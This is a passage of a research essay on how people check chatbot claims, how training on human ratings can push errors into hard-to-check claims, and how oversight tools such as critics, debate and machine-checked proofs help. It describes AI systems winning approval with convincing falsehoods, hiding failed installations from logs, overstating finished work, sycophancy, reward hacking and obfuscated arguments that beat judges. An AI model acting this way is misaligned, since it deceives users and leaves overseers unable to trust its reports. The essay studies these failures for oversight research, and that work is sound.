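A citation that a reader doesn't open is evidence that an answer is right only if right answers carry citations more often than wrong ones do. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers told chatbots to cite their sources. The chatbots did so in 86% to 94% of responses, depending on the region, and how often a model cited sources did not predict its accuracy. When nearly every answer has a citation, a reader can learn little about whether an answer is right from the fact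 that it has one. If the planner doesn't open the link to the ministry report, they have little more reason to trust the quotation than if there were no link.

### Stated confidence, length and fluency

When we judge what other people say, we often take hesitation as a sign of doubt and a long, fluent answer as a sign of knowledge. These signals work because most people find it hard to talk at length about a subject they don't know well. But a language model can write a long, fluent argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, as the paired explanations from ChatGPT show.

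*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how much people learn from such signals. Its 301 participants estimated how likely an AI's answer to a test question was to be right. They saw the answer and the explanation but not the model's internal confidence, which is the probability the model assigned to the answer. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old.

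We can measure how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones by how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, while the ratings of participants who read ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that their explanations did not convey.

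In a further experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and the confidence they expressed. Participants rated answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) as more likely to be right than those with short ones (24 to 34 words). They gave the lowest ratings to answers with only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the test just described, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the statement, a difference that could easily be chance.

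Steyvers and colleagues also found that people generally overestimated how often the models were right. But the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Even participants who correctly judged the models' usual accuracy would have overestimated it on these questions. The effect of length does not depend on this choice of questions.

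In one experiment, participants were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". The wording was uninformative because the researchers had assigned it without regard to the model's actual confidence. When the researchers reanalysed only the cases where the two happened to match, they found that participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence is therefore useful if it reflects the model's actual confidence, and misleading otherwise.

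However, participants' own answers did not improve. They had to choose an answer to each multiple-choice question, and they could know that an answer was doubtful without knowing which one was right. A planner given the same warning could leave the doubtful claim out.

Some systems show uncertainty separately from the text. Li and Aral coloured parts of the AI's text to mark low confidence, or both low and high confidence. Both displays lowered trust in the result, even the one that marked some passages as highly certain. People may have taken the colours partly as a general warning that the AI could be wrong.

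*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared more detailed displays of uncertainty. Each of its 192 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of an AI that was right on four of them. They could open links or search the web before answering. A quarter of them saw no uncertainty information, and another quarter saw one bar for the uncertainty of the AI's whole answer. Others saw a diagram of the separate claims for and against the answer, each with its own percentage, and the rest saw the AI's answer with uncertain words shaded red.

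With the single bar, participants reported using a web search for 51.2% of the wrong answers and 39.7% of the right ones. With the diagram, recorded searches were about twice as common when the AI was wrong (33.9%) as when it was right (15.7%), and people also opened links more often. So these two displays helped people direct their checks towards errors. The shaded words did no better at this than no display.

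But the diagram also reduced checking overall. Participants who saw it searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for those with no display, and opened links on 31.8% compared with 55.7%. Even when the AI was wrong, they searched only about as often as the group without a display did overall. The diagram seems to have helped people recognize when they could skip a search, but prompted few additional ones. Both groups got about 65% of the answers right, so less checking would be a good result if it saved effort, but participants who saw the diagram took no less time. They may have spent the time they saved on searching reading the diagram.

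The shaded words, by contrast, raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and participants remained about as confident in their own answers as those without a display. Some said the shading guided their attention, while others called it "visual noise". We can't attribute the contrast to the level of detail alone, because the researchers also calculated the uncertainty differently. The bar and the diagram showed the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, while the shading was based on the probability the model had given each word as it wrote. That probability partly measures how predictable the wording is. The display could shade "often" because the model was almost as likely to write "frequently", which makes no difference to the patient, and leave the name of the wrong drug unshaded.

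## What a model gains when hard claims go unchecked

So far, the planner's checking habits have not affected where the chatbot makes errors, but they could in two ways. Training can favour errors that people don't notice, even if nothing in the model resembles an intention to deceive. A capable enough model might also predict which claims people will check and behave differently on the others. There is much more evidence for the training effect than for the prediction, but both would make errors more common among the claims people accept without checking.

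### The same number of errors, harder to find

In the earlier example, there are 100 easy claims and 100 hard ones, and 20 of the 200 are wrong. The planner knows only the overall error rate of 10%, so they check every easy claim, which catches 90% of the errors in that group, and accept every hard claim unchecked. As before, accepting a true claim gains 20 minutes, accepting a false one loses 100, and checking an easy claim takes 2.

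| | Errors spread evenly | Errors mostly in hard claims |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong easy claims | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong hard claims | 10 | 18 |
| Errors the planner finds | 9 | 1.8 |
| Errors that reach the memo | 11 | 18.2 |
| Average gain per hard claim (minutes) | 8 | −1.6 |
| Planner's total gain (minutes) | 2,300 | 1,580 |

The planner expects to gain 8 minutes per hard claim in both cases, and doesn't notice the loss in the second.

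The chatbot looks much better because the planner finds about two errors instead of nine. A developer who scored chatbots by the errors people report would give this one a higher score, even though it makes just as many errors.

Knowing about the pattern only partly helps the planner. At error rates of 2% and 18%, the best policy is to accept the easy claims and leave out all the hard ones. The total gain is 1,760 minutes, well below 2,300, because the planner gives up 82 true claims to avoid 18 false ones.

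A lower overall error rate doesn't guarantee that the planner is better off. If the chatbot got 1% of the easy claims and 17% of the hard ones wrong, its overall error rate would be only 9%. But a planner who still checked the easy claims and accepted the hard ones would gain 1,730 minutes from this chatbot, compared with 2,300 from the one that is wrong 10% of the time on both.

Errors can also become concentrated in hard claims without doing harm. If the chatbot's easy claims improve from 10% wrong to 2% and its hard claims stay at 10%, the planner gains 2,540 minutes. The planner is harmed when hard claims get worse, and with these stakes, accepting them becomes a mistake once more than one in six is wrong. So it matters whether training only fails to improve hard claims or makes them less reliable.

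### Effort moves towards what is measured

Economists have a standard explanation for the neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how to pay people when some parts of their work are hard to measure. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics say teachers paid this way will spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, because the tests don't measure them.

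In the simplest version of the argument, effort is equally tiring whichever part of the job it goes into. A teacher then puts each extra hour into whatever pays more. If the school pays for test scores and can't measure curiosity, even a small bonus moves all the teacher's effort into test preparation. A fixed salary can be better, if teachers still do a reasonable amount of work without the bonus. More generally, the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the incentives should be for the parts that compete with it.

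Incentives can also lead people to corrupt the measure itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave students the answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

RLHF directs a model's improvement toward errors that raters would notice, because correcting other errors doesn't raise its ratings. Suppose raters check 80% of easy claims and catch 90% of the errors in those they check, but check only 10% of hard claims and catch 30% of the errors in those. They will notice 72% of false easy claims and 3% of false hard ones.

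Suppose one change to the model would cut the error rate on hard claims from 20% to 10%. Raters would then find errors in 3 fewer of every 1,000 hard claims. Another change would make the model sound more authoritative, leading raters to approve 10 more of every 1,000. The second change would improve the ratings more than three times as much as the first, so training would favour it even if it made the claims slightly less accurate.

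The harm may be smaller than this, because training a model to be accurate on claims that are easy to check could also make it more accurate on hard ones, much as good preparation for a reading test may make students better readers. The size of this effect has to be measured, since we can't deduce it from the multitask argument.

The equivalent of the fixed salary would be to rate only the claims that raters can check. Training would then stop rewarding convincing errors in the claims they can't check, but it would also put no direct pressure on the model to get those claims right.

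### What raters prefer when they cannot check

Raters sometimes prefer a convincing falsehood. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied the tendency of models to agree with users at the expense of the truth. They collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write two answers to each, one that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the user and explained why. Paid raters chose between the answers without using the internet or other fact-checking tools. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the more difficult misconceptions.

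The reward model behind Claude 2, an AI model Anthropic released in 2023, had the same weakness. On the most difficult misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer higher than the explained correction 45% of the time. It scored agreement higher than a correction without an explanation for 95% of all misconceptions, though this may partly reflect a tendency to favor answers with some explanation.

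The researchers also had such a reward model choose the best of 4,096 answers to each misconception, all generated by a model told to be sycophantic. For the most difficult misconceptions, about 75% of its choices endorsed the falsehood. A perfect judge would have chosen a falsehood from the same answers only about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model chose a falsehood when a truthful answer was available.

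The researchers made this test deliberately severe by selecting the agreeing answers for persuasiveness. They measured "difficulty" by the probability Claude 2 assigned to the misconception being true, which reflects plausibility rather than the effort of checking. In 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's training data, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, but raters also favoured truthful answers. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so the ratings can't have been the only cause of its sycophancy.

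### Training that made errors more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training changes the errors that people accept. They tested two small models before and after RLHF. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answer. Thirty-five raters had the passage but only three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. The other model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one using tests they wrote themselves.

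The scores used in training imitated human judgment. For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments and another based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
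|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All judgments that were mistaken, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All judgments that were mistaken, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

With the task-specific reward, the false acceptance rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions and 18.3 on programming. Raters approved more outputs overall, but the models did not become noticeably more accurate. In one of the reading conditions, raters did worse than random guessing.

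The raters put in at least as much effort after training as before. They still used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and on programs they spent slightly longer (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In terms of the single-claim rule, training lowered the detection probability, so the planner could check as conscientiously as ever and still accept more false claims.

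When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed scores, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### Problems with the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems. In the reading task, the reward model scored arguments without access to the passage, so it couldn't determine which answers were right. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage, which in more than 85% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question.

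A model in that position can do little except guess and sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

The researchers then corrected the setup that used the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer model that could read it, and had that model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose to about 70% during training, whereas the original model's accuracy had fallen slightly as its scores rose. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the newer model learned almost nothing, though its accuracy did not fall as its scores rose. So the original pattern depended on the older model or its prompts as well as on the missing text.

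Wen and colleagues replied that omitting the passage was deliberate, because real raters don't have time to read a long article for every answer and many developers shorten texts to save computing power. The first reason is partly convincing, since a reward model without the passage is a reasonable stand-in for a rater who can't check a claim. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer, because developers would normally want that model to have a chance of being right.

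The reply by Chandna and colleagues does not refute all of the evidence, because it corrected only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with human raters. In those tests, people accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models, even though they put no less effort into checking them. The programming result may be more robust, since rewarding programs that pass two simple tests is close to how the raters judged them, but nobody has rerun that experiment with the full problem descriptions.

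The claim that this happened under standard RLHF does not hold up, so the 24.1 points are a poor estimate of what ordinary training does to a chatbot. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and their corrected experiment fits the multitask argument quite well. Once the reward model had the evidence needed to identify right answers, training made the language model more accurate.

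### Raters who see only part of the work

More time would not help raters who can't see what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues consider an agent that installs software while a rater reads a log of its work. If an installation fails and the agent suppresses the error message, the log looks the same as if the agent had never attempted it.

Suppose the user values no attempt at 0, an openly reported failure at −5 and a hidden failure at −6, because hiding a failure makes it harder to fix. A rater who sees a clean log and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure will value the log at −1.2. A hidden failure, the worst outcome, therefore gets a better rating than an openly reported one unless the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than about 83% likely.

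Lang and colleagues prove a general result about such cases. Let J be the average value of the model's behaviour and J_obs the value that raters think it has. Raters overestimate some outcomes and underestimate others, so

J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation.

If neither the behaviour that is really best nor the behaviour that looks best to raters is best on both measures, moving from the first to the second raises J_obs and lowers J. J_obs − J therefore increases, which can happen only if raters overestimate more, underestimate less, or both.

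The researchers call it "deceptive inflation" when overestimation and J_obs both increase. The definition does not require intent to deceive. When answers are simply right or wrong and raters are sure of their verdicts, average overestimation is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted.

Reducing how much raters underestimate an AI's work counts as a failure, called overjustification, when it lowers the work's real value. For example, a doctoral student might spend an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. An AI could similarly fill an answer with supporting detail because raters are too suspicious of short ones. General suspicion doesn't solve the problem, because it can lead to more effort spent on appearances.

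The proof concerns behaviour that is optimal for the ratings and assumes unlimited comparisons between outputs. It doesn't establish how far real training goes in this direction. The problem would disappear if raters reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the model tends to behave, because they would know how often a failure has occurred when the log looks clean. For the planner, this would be like knowing that 18% of hard claims are wrong instead of relying on the 10% average. Lang and colleagues consider such raters unrealistic.

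### A recommender who anticipates checks

Nothing so far requires a model to predict what its overseers will do. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (Gao and Ma, 2026) analyses a source that does make such predictions, though the source is an online platform, not an AI. The platform knows whether a product is good and earns more if consumers choose it over a safe alternative. Consumers don't know whether the product is good, but can check at a cost that varies from person to person.

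Consumers follow almost the same rule as the planner. They work out the average loss from accepting a recommendation unchecked, which corresponds to e × L, and they check when checking would cost them less than that. The rest accept without checking, as long as recommended products are worth having on average. Each additional false recommendation earns money from those who don't check, but it also raises the average loss, so more people check.

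If the platform decides about each product separately and the safe alternative earns a quarter as much, a false recommendation is worth making as long as more than a quarter of consumers accept without checking. The platform keeps adding bad products until that share falls to a quarter or it is recommending everything. Easier checking helps consumers here because the share falls to a quarter sooner.

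The result can reverse if the platform commits to a policy in advance and consumers know what it is. In one example, 70% of consumers can check cheaply, and the other 30% face costs that are twenty times as high on average. While checking is still fairly expensive, the platform recommends few bad products to keep many of the first group from checking. As checking gets cheaper, this requires better recommendations. At some point the platform stops trying and exploits the people who still don't check. The share of bad products that it recommends jumps from 39% to 92%, and consumers as a whole become 6% worse off.

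So a tool that makes checking easier for everyone could still harm the overseers who check least. Whether this applies to AI depends partly on what overseers know. Gao and Ma assume that consumers know how often recommendations are false and that a check always reveals the truth. Overseers who learn mainly from easy claims may not notice that the hard ones have got worse, so they wouldn't check more. An AI would then gain even more from false claims than Gao and Ma's model implies.

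Gao and Ma also assume that a given consumer finds every recommendation equally hard to check. If some were harder than others and the platform knew which, then by the same reasoning its false recommendations would probably be mostly among the hard ones. The platform has an obvious reason to mislead, since it earns more from one product, but a chatbot gains nothing from a false statement about speed limits unless the statement serves some aim, such as getting a high rating or appearing to have finished a task.

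### What human liars do

People who lie seem to consider whether their claims can be checked. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014), in *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, had 38 people write truthful or false accounts of what they had done in the previous half hour. Liars included fewer details that an investigator could check than truth-tellers did, but just as many uncheckable ones. Counting only the checkable details classified 79% of participants correctly, compared with 63% when counting all details.

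In *Can I borrow your alibi?* (2014), pairs of participants described an activity they had either done together or only pretended to share. Truth-tellers offered evidence that they had been together, while liars focused on making their story hard to refute. The researchers' method classified 88% of the pairs correctly.

Lies were easier to distinguish from truths when people knew about this method in advance, presumably because honest people could add checkable details and liars mostly could not. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher tested this in *The verifiability approach* with 44 mock criminals and 43 innocent participants, warning half of them that checkability would matter.

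The liars in these experiments left out checkable details rather than adding uncheckable ones, probably because few checkable facts supported their story. The results are evidence that a source with something to hide avoids claims people can check, but counting checkable details would probably not expose a mostly accurate AI. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time can surround one false claim about the research with dozens of accurate quotations, and its answer would look truthful by the standards of these experiments.

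### Evidence from deployed models

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the most direct account of this pattern in deployed models. It is based mainly on one researcher's experience of using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two earlier Anthropic models, for long and difficult tasks. The models often exaggerated what they had achieved, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they had not. This happened mostly on larger tasks and tasks that a program couldn't easily check. The models were most likely to skip difficult parts whose absence would not be obvious.

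The essay attributes the behaviour to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training, not to deliberate sabotage. When the researcher asked a model directly whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. A model that was systematically concealing unfinished work would be unlikely to do that, although the answer also suggests that the model had this information when it claimed to be done.

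The researcher estimated about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the result. These are one user's impressions, and according to the essay, the way the researcher uses AI makes such problems more common and more visible.

There is also more systematic evidence that later training changes how models respond to people. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models from different points in training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely abandoned an answer when a user objected, while every version with further training sometimes did. This fits the idea that training for approval produces agreement. However, the further training includes imitating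 example conversations as well as learning from preferences, so the comparison doesn't show that ratings are responsible.

It also does not show that users accept more false claims as a result. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research on sycophancy and found that it does not evaluate how people perceive the answers. Wen and colleagues did measure whether people accepted answers, but the answers came from small models they trained themselves.

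A more reassuring essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, argues that people can still understand what current models do by reviewing their work directly, and that if another model's help is sometimes useful, it is only because the records are long. Even if this is right, the incentive remains, because many claims that people could check with enough time still go unchecked.

This evidence is hard to interpret mainly because tasks that are hard to check are often also hard to do. A model would make more mistakes on them even if people's checking habits had never affected its training. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare claims that are equally difficult for the model but differ in how easily people can check them, and see whether the error rates diverge as training on human ratings continues. No such comparison exists for a deployed model.

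The evidence that models anticipate checks is weaker still. Showing that they do would take an experiment that randomly assigned which claims a model had good reason to expect would be checked, and found more errors in the claims it expected to go unchecked. The Redwood Research observations don't include such a comparison, and Gao and Ma's results show what a self-interested recommender would do, not that any chatbot is one.

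## Tools that make hard claims easier to check

If errors are concentrated in claims that people rarely check, one remedy is to make those claims easier to check. A tool can do this by making a check faster or more likely to reveal an error, and for the planner's hardest claims the second matters more. When 20% of hard claims are wrong, the eight-minute skim of abstracts loses an average of 6 minutes per claim. A tool that did the same skim instantly would gain 2 minutes per claim. A tool that still took eight minutes but revealed 90% of the errors instead of 30% would gain 6.

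### Critics

A critic is a model that points out possible errors in another model's output. McAleese and colleagues presented an early one, CriticGPT, in 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises this and related work, in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and model-written code, but critics also reported problems that did not exist. People did better with CriticGPT than without it, but according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the person and the AI together did no better than the AI alone.

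False objections can cancel out a critic's benefit. Suppose reading the critic's comments takes the planner 2 minutes, and the critic objects to 60% of false claims but also to 40% of true ones. A planner who drops every claim the critic objects to loses 0.4 minutes per claim, slightly worse than leaving out all the hard claims. But if each objection cites a passage that lets the planner settle the matter in 3 more minutes, the planner can keep the true claims and gain 4.7 minutes on average. A critic's usefulness therefore depends on how easily the planner can check its objections, as well as on how many errors it finds.

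Elasky and colleagues tested critics with AI judges instead of people. A strong model solved programming or logic puzzles, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a version in which the first model argued for its solution without a critic. In three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic lowered the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected correct solutions about as often as they did without it. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

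In the pairs where it failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also did less checking of their own. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, one judge had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had written. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people also opened the evidence less often when they had an explanation to read.

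Critics also have to improve as the models they criticise improve. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were better critics but also produced outputs that were harder to criticise. Which effect is stronger may differ between tasks.

### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a form of scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. Each model is meant to expose the other's errors, so the judge has to settle only the point on which the models disagree.

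*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One model writes a large change to a program. The other says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step to defend it, and the second disputes one step, which relies on a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. A person can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

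How much of a debate does the judge have to read? Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, answer this for problems that a computer could solve in a series of simple logical steps. Alice, the first debater, writes down the result of every step. Bob either accepts them all or points to one that doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads which step Bob chose, then Alice's result for that step and the two inputs. Naming one of s steps takes log₂(s) binary digits, or bits, so the judge reads at most

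log₂(s) + 3 bits.

For a computation of about a million steps, that is 23 bits. More generally, the researchers prove that if a debate of reasonable length can settle a problem, then some debate can settle it with the judge reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

This greatly reduces the judge's work, but it assumes that each step is plainly right or wrong. If the debaters narrow their dispute about speed limits to whether one influential study chose suitable comparison towns, that one question might still take the planner days to answer. The calculation also assumes that Bob always finds an error if there is one, because debate reduces the judge's work by relying on the opponent to detect errors.

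### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates with human judges and debaters in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for the opponent to find. They call this the obfuscated-argument problem.

Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 technical steps, one of which is wrong, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob may be sure that the conclusion is false, but he has to challenge a particular step. If he picks one at random, the judge will find it sound 99 times out of 100. An argument with 100 correct steps would also pass this check, so the judge can't tell the two arguments apart.

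One way around this is to require Alice to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own calculation is short.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still splits her argument into steps, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each step is to be true. Alice then picks a step and argues that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step. In the example, Bob can give every step a probability of 99%. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so she can't show that any of these estimates is unreasonable. If the steps are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, it has only a 37% chance of being true on Bob's estimates, so Alice has failed to establish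 it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a false argument with about as much computing effort as Alice uses. But some true arguments also lose. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps, all of them correct, lowering each step's probability from 100% to 99% cuts the conclusion's probability to 37%. The researchers call such an argument unstable. Their protocol rejects it, or withholds in the planner's terms, because it can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. An honest Alice can win if she finds an argument that doesn't depend on every step, such as one supported by so many separate tests that one or two unsound ones hardly matter.

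These theorems are about idealised debaters, and they were hard to check. In an early version of the paper, the definition of stability led to an error in the main result. Three of the coauthors found and corrected it.

### Debate with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people who knew little about the subject. The 507 judgments in the experiments covered ten scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read the AI's arguments, and chose again. About half held a false general belief about the topic at the start. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of at most 100 words.

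Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. Among people who instead questioned a single AI arguing for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than chance, and the debate group started below chance. Anything that made these participants unsure enough to guess would have raised their accuracy to 50%, about half of the gain. They still chose the false statement 42% of the time after reading a model's argument against it.

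Combining several people's judgments worked somewhat better. When the researchers grouped participants and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident votes, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further improvement. Confident answers were also more likely to be right. Participants who judged a debate alone or before a discussion were right 61.3% of the time, but for the 27.6% of their answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, the figure was 75.0%. An overseer who accepted only these confident verdicts would leave most claims undecided and still be wrong about a quarter of the rest.

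Carro and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and report that debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from debaters finding the relevant passage. Debate could help the planner in this way, since the chatbot can search far more studies than the planner has time to read, but only if the planner can open the passages that the debaters quote.

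Results with AI judges are mixed. In the same experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. *VeRA* (2026) reports a much larger benefit from a more elaborate debate about 195 proposed answers to 58 problems. A single AI judge accepted about 25 of the 137 wrong answers, while the debate system accepted 3 and also rejected fewer right answers. But the debate system used up to 25 model calls per answer instead of one, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computing.

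Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first critique. In the model pairs where the critic helped, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A busy overseer may get nearly as much from one good objection as from a long argument.

Debate could also shape what models learn, if developers reward debaters for winning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies this in RLAIF, a version of RLHF in which an AI judge replaces human raters. Debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task better. But the researchers think that with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict what they can do.

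### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

The experiment by Wen and colleagues showed how training can make errors harder to notice. Prover-verifier training, which Kirchner and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, is meant to make them easier to notice. One model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, judges whether they are correct. In some rounds the prover is rewarded for writing correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in others for writing wrong ones that it accepts. Because the verifier learns from both, the prover has to write correct solutions that the verifier can tell from the most convincing wrong ones if it is to keep being rewarded for them.

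If this works, anyone who reads the solution is more likely to detect an error. But as Elasky and colleagues point out, the method makes reasoning easier to follow and does not directly aim at true conclusions. It also uses a small model as a stand-in for a person, and different things may be hard for each. The verifier has to be trained on solutions already marked right or wrong, which are easy to get for arithmetic but very hard to get for claims about what most research shows.

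### Splitting a task into parts

Decomposition breaks a hard judgment into smaller ones. The planner can't judge the chatbot's summary of the research in an afternoon, but they can check whether a particular study exists, whether it found fewer injuries, and whether the town also redesigned its streets.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split questions into an average of about nine parts, answer each part and state its confidence. People answered the parts on which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined everything into a final answer.

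The method raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on factual questions that need a web search and by 25 points on questions about long texts. However, the model passed only 0.5% of the parts of the long-text questions to people, so human judgment probably contributed little to that improvement. On a set of very difficult science questions, accuracy fell by 41.7 points. The eight question sets had only 122 questions in total, so each figure comes from a small sample.

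The method did worst on questions about deception, getting none right. Participants had to decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. If the conversation was about gardening, the model split it into questions about gardening, and nobody was asked whether the AI was deceiving the user. The auditors in Griffith and colleagues' interviews had a similar problem when they verified each element of an estimate but missed that the whole was unreasonable. Decomposition makes each part easier to check, but it can make people less likely to notice an error that no single part contains.

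### Machine-checked proof

A proof assistant such as Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to verify each logical step.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the largest example so far. The theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, lists the building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Over 24 days, staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote it as about 43.1 million lines of Lean. A month earlier, Claude had produced 13 million lines in 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*.

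Nobody has to read those lines to know that the proof is valid. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues state in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, verified every logical step. Agents can make mistakes or try to cheat, but an invalid step will pass only if the kernel itself has a fault.

A person still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019), an earlier formalisation of the statement alone, the theorem that every finite simple group belongs to one of the known types takes up a few lines. But those lines use terms such as "sporadic group", which requires defining 26 groups. If one definition were wrong, Lean could verify a valid proof of a different theorem.

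The reader also has to check what the proof assumes. Van Doorn's version openly included an axiom that let him omit proofs, because he wanted to record only the statement. With such an axiom, Lean would accept any statement, true or false. Proof assistants can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so this check takes little effort.

The project found 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published one. The most substantial involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the team found a problem in a published argument and used a different one. A reader who checks the statement of the theorem instead of the steps of the proof can accept the result even though some of the published steps were wrong, and doesn't have to decide which mathematicians or agents to trust.

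Few claims that overseers face have a formal statement. A programmer can sometimes write a formal specification for code, but it has to cover everything that matters. In the billing task that Dissanayake and colleagues used, the faulty code ignored refunds. If the specification had also left out refunds, a computer could have proved that the faulty code met it. The planner can't write a formal version of the claim about speed limits, because "works" and "most research" have no agreed formal meaning.

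### Whether help preserves people's own corrections

Any of these tools could also do harm by leading people to repeat the model's errors. Shi and colleagues ran the largest test of this on tasks that matter for AI safety. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items in eight sets, including factual questions, unsafe plans by AI agents, and conversations in which an AI might be lying. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

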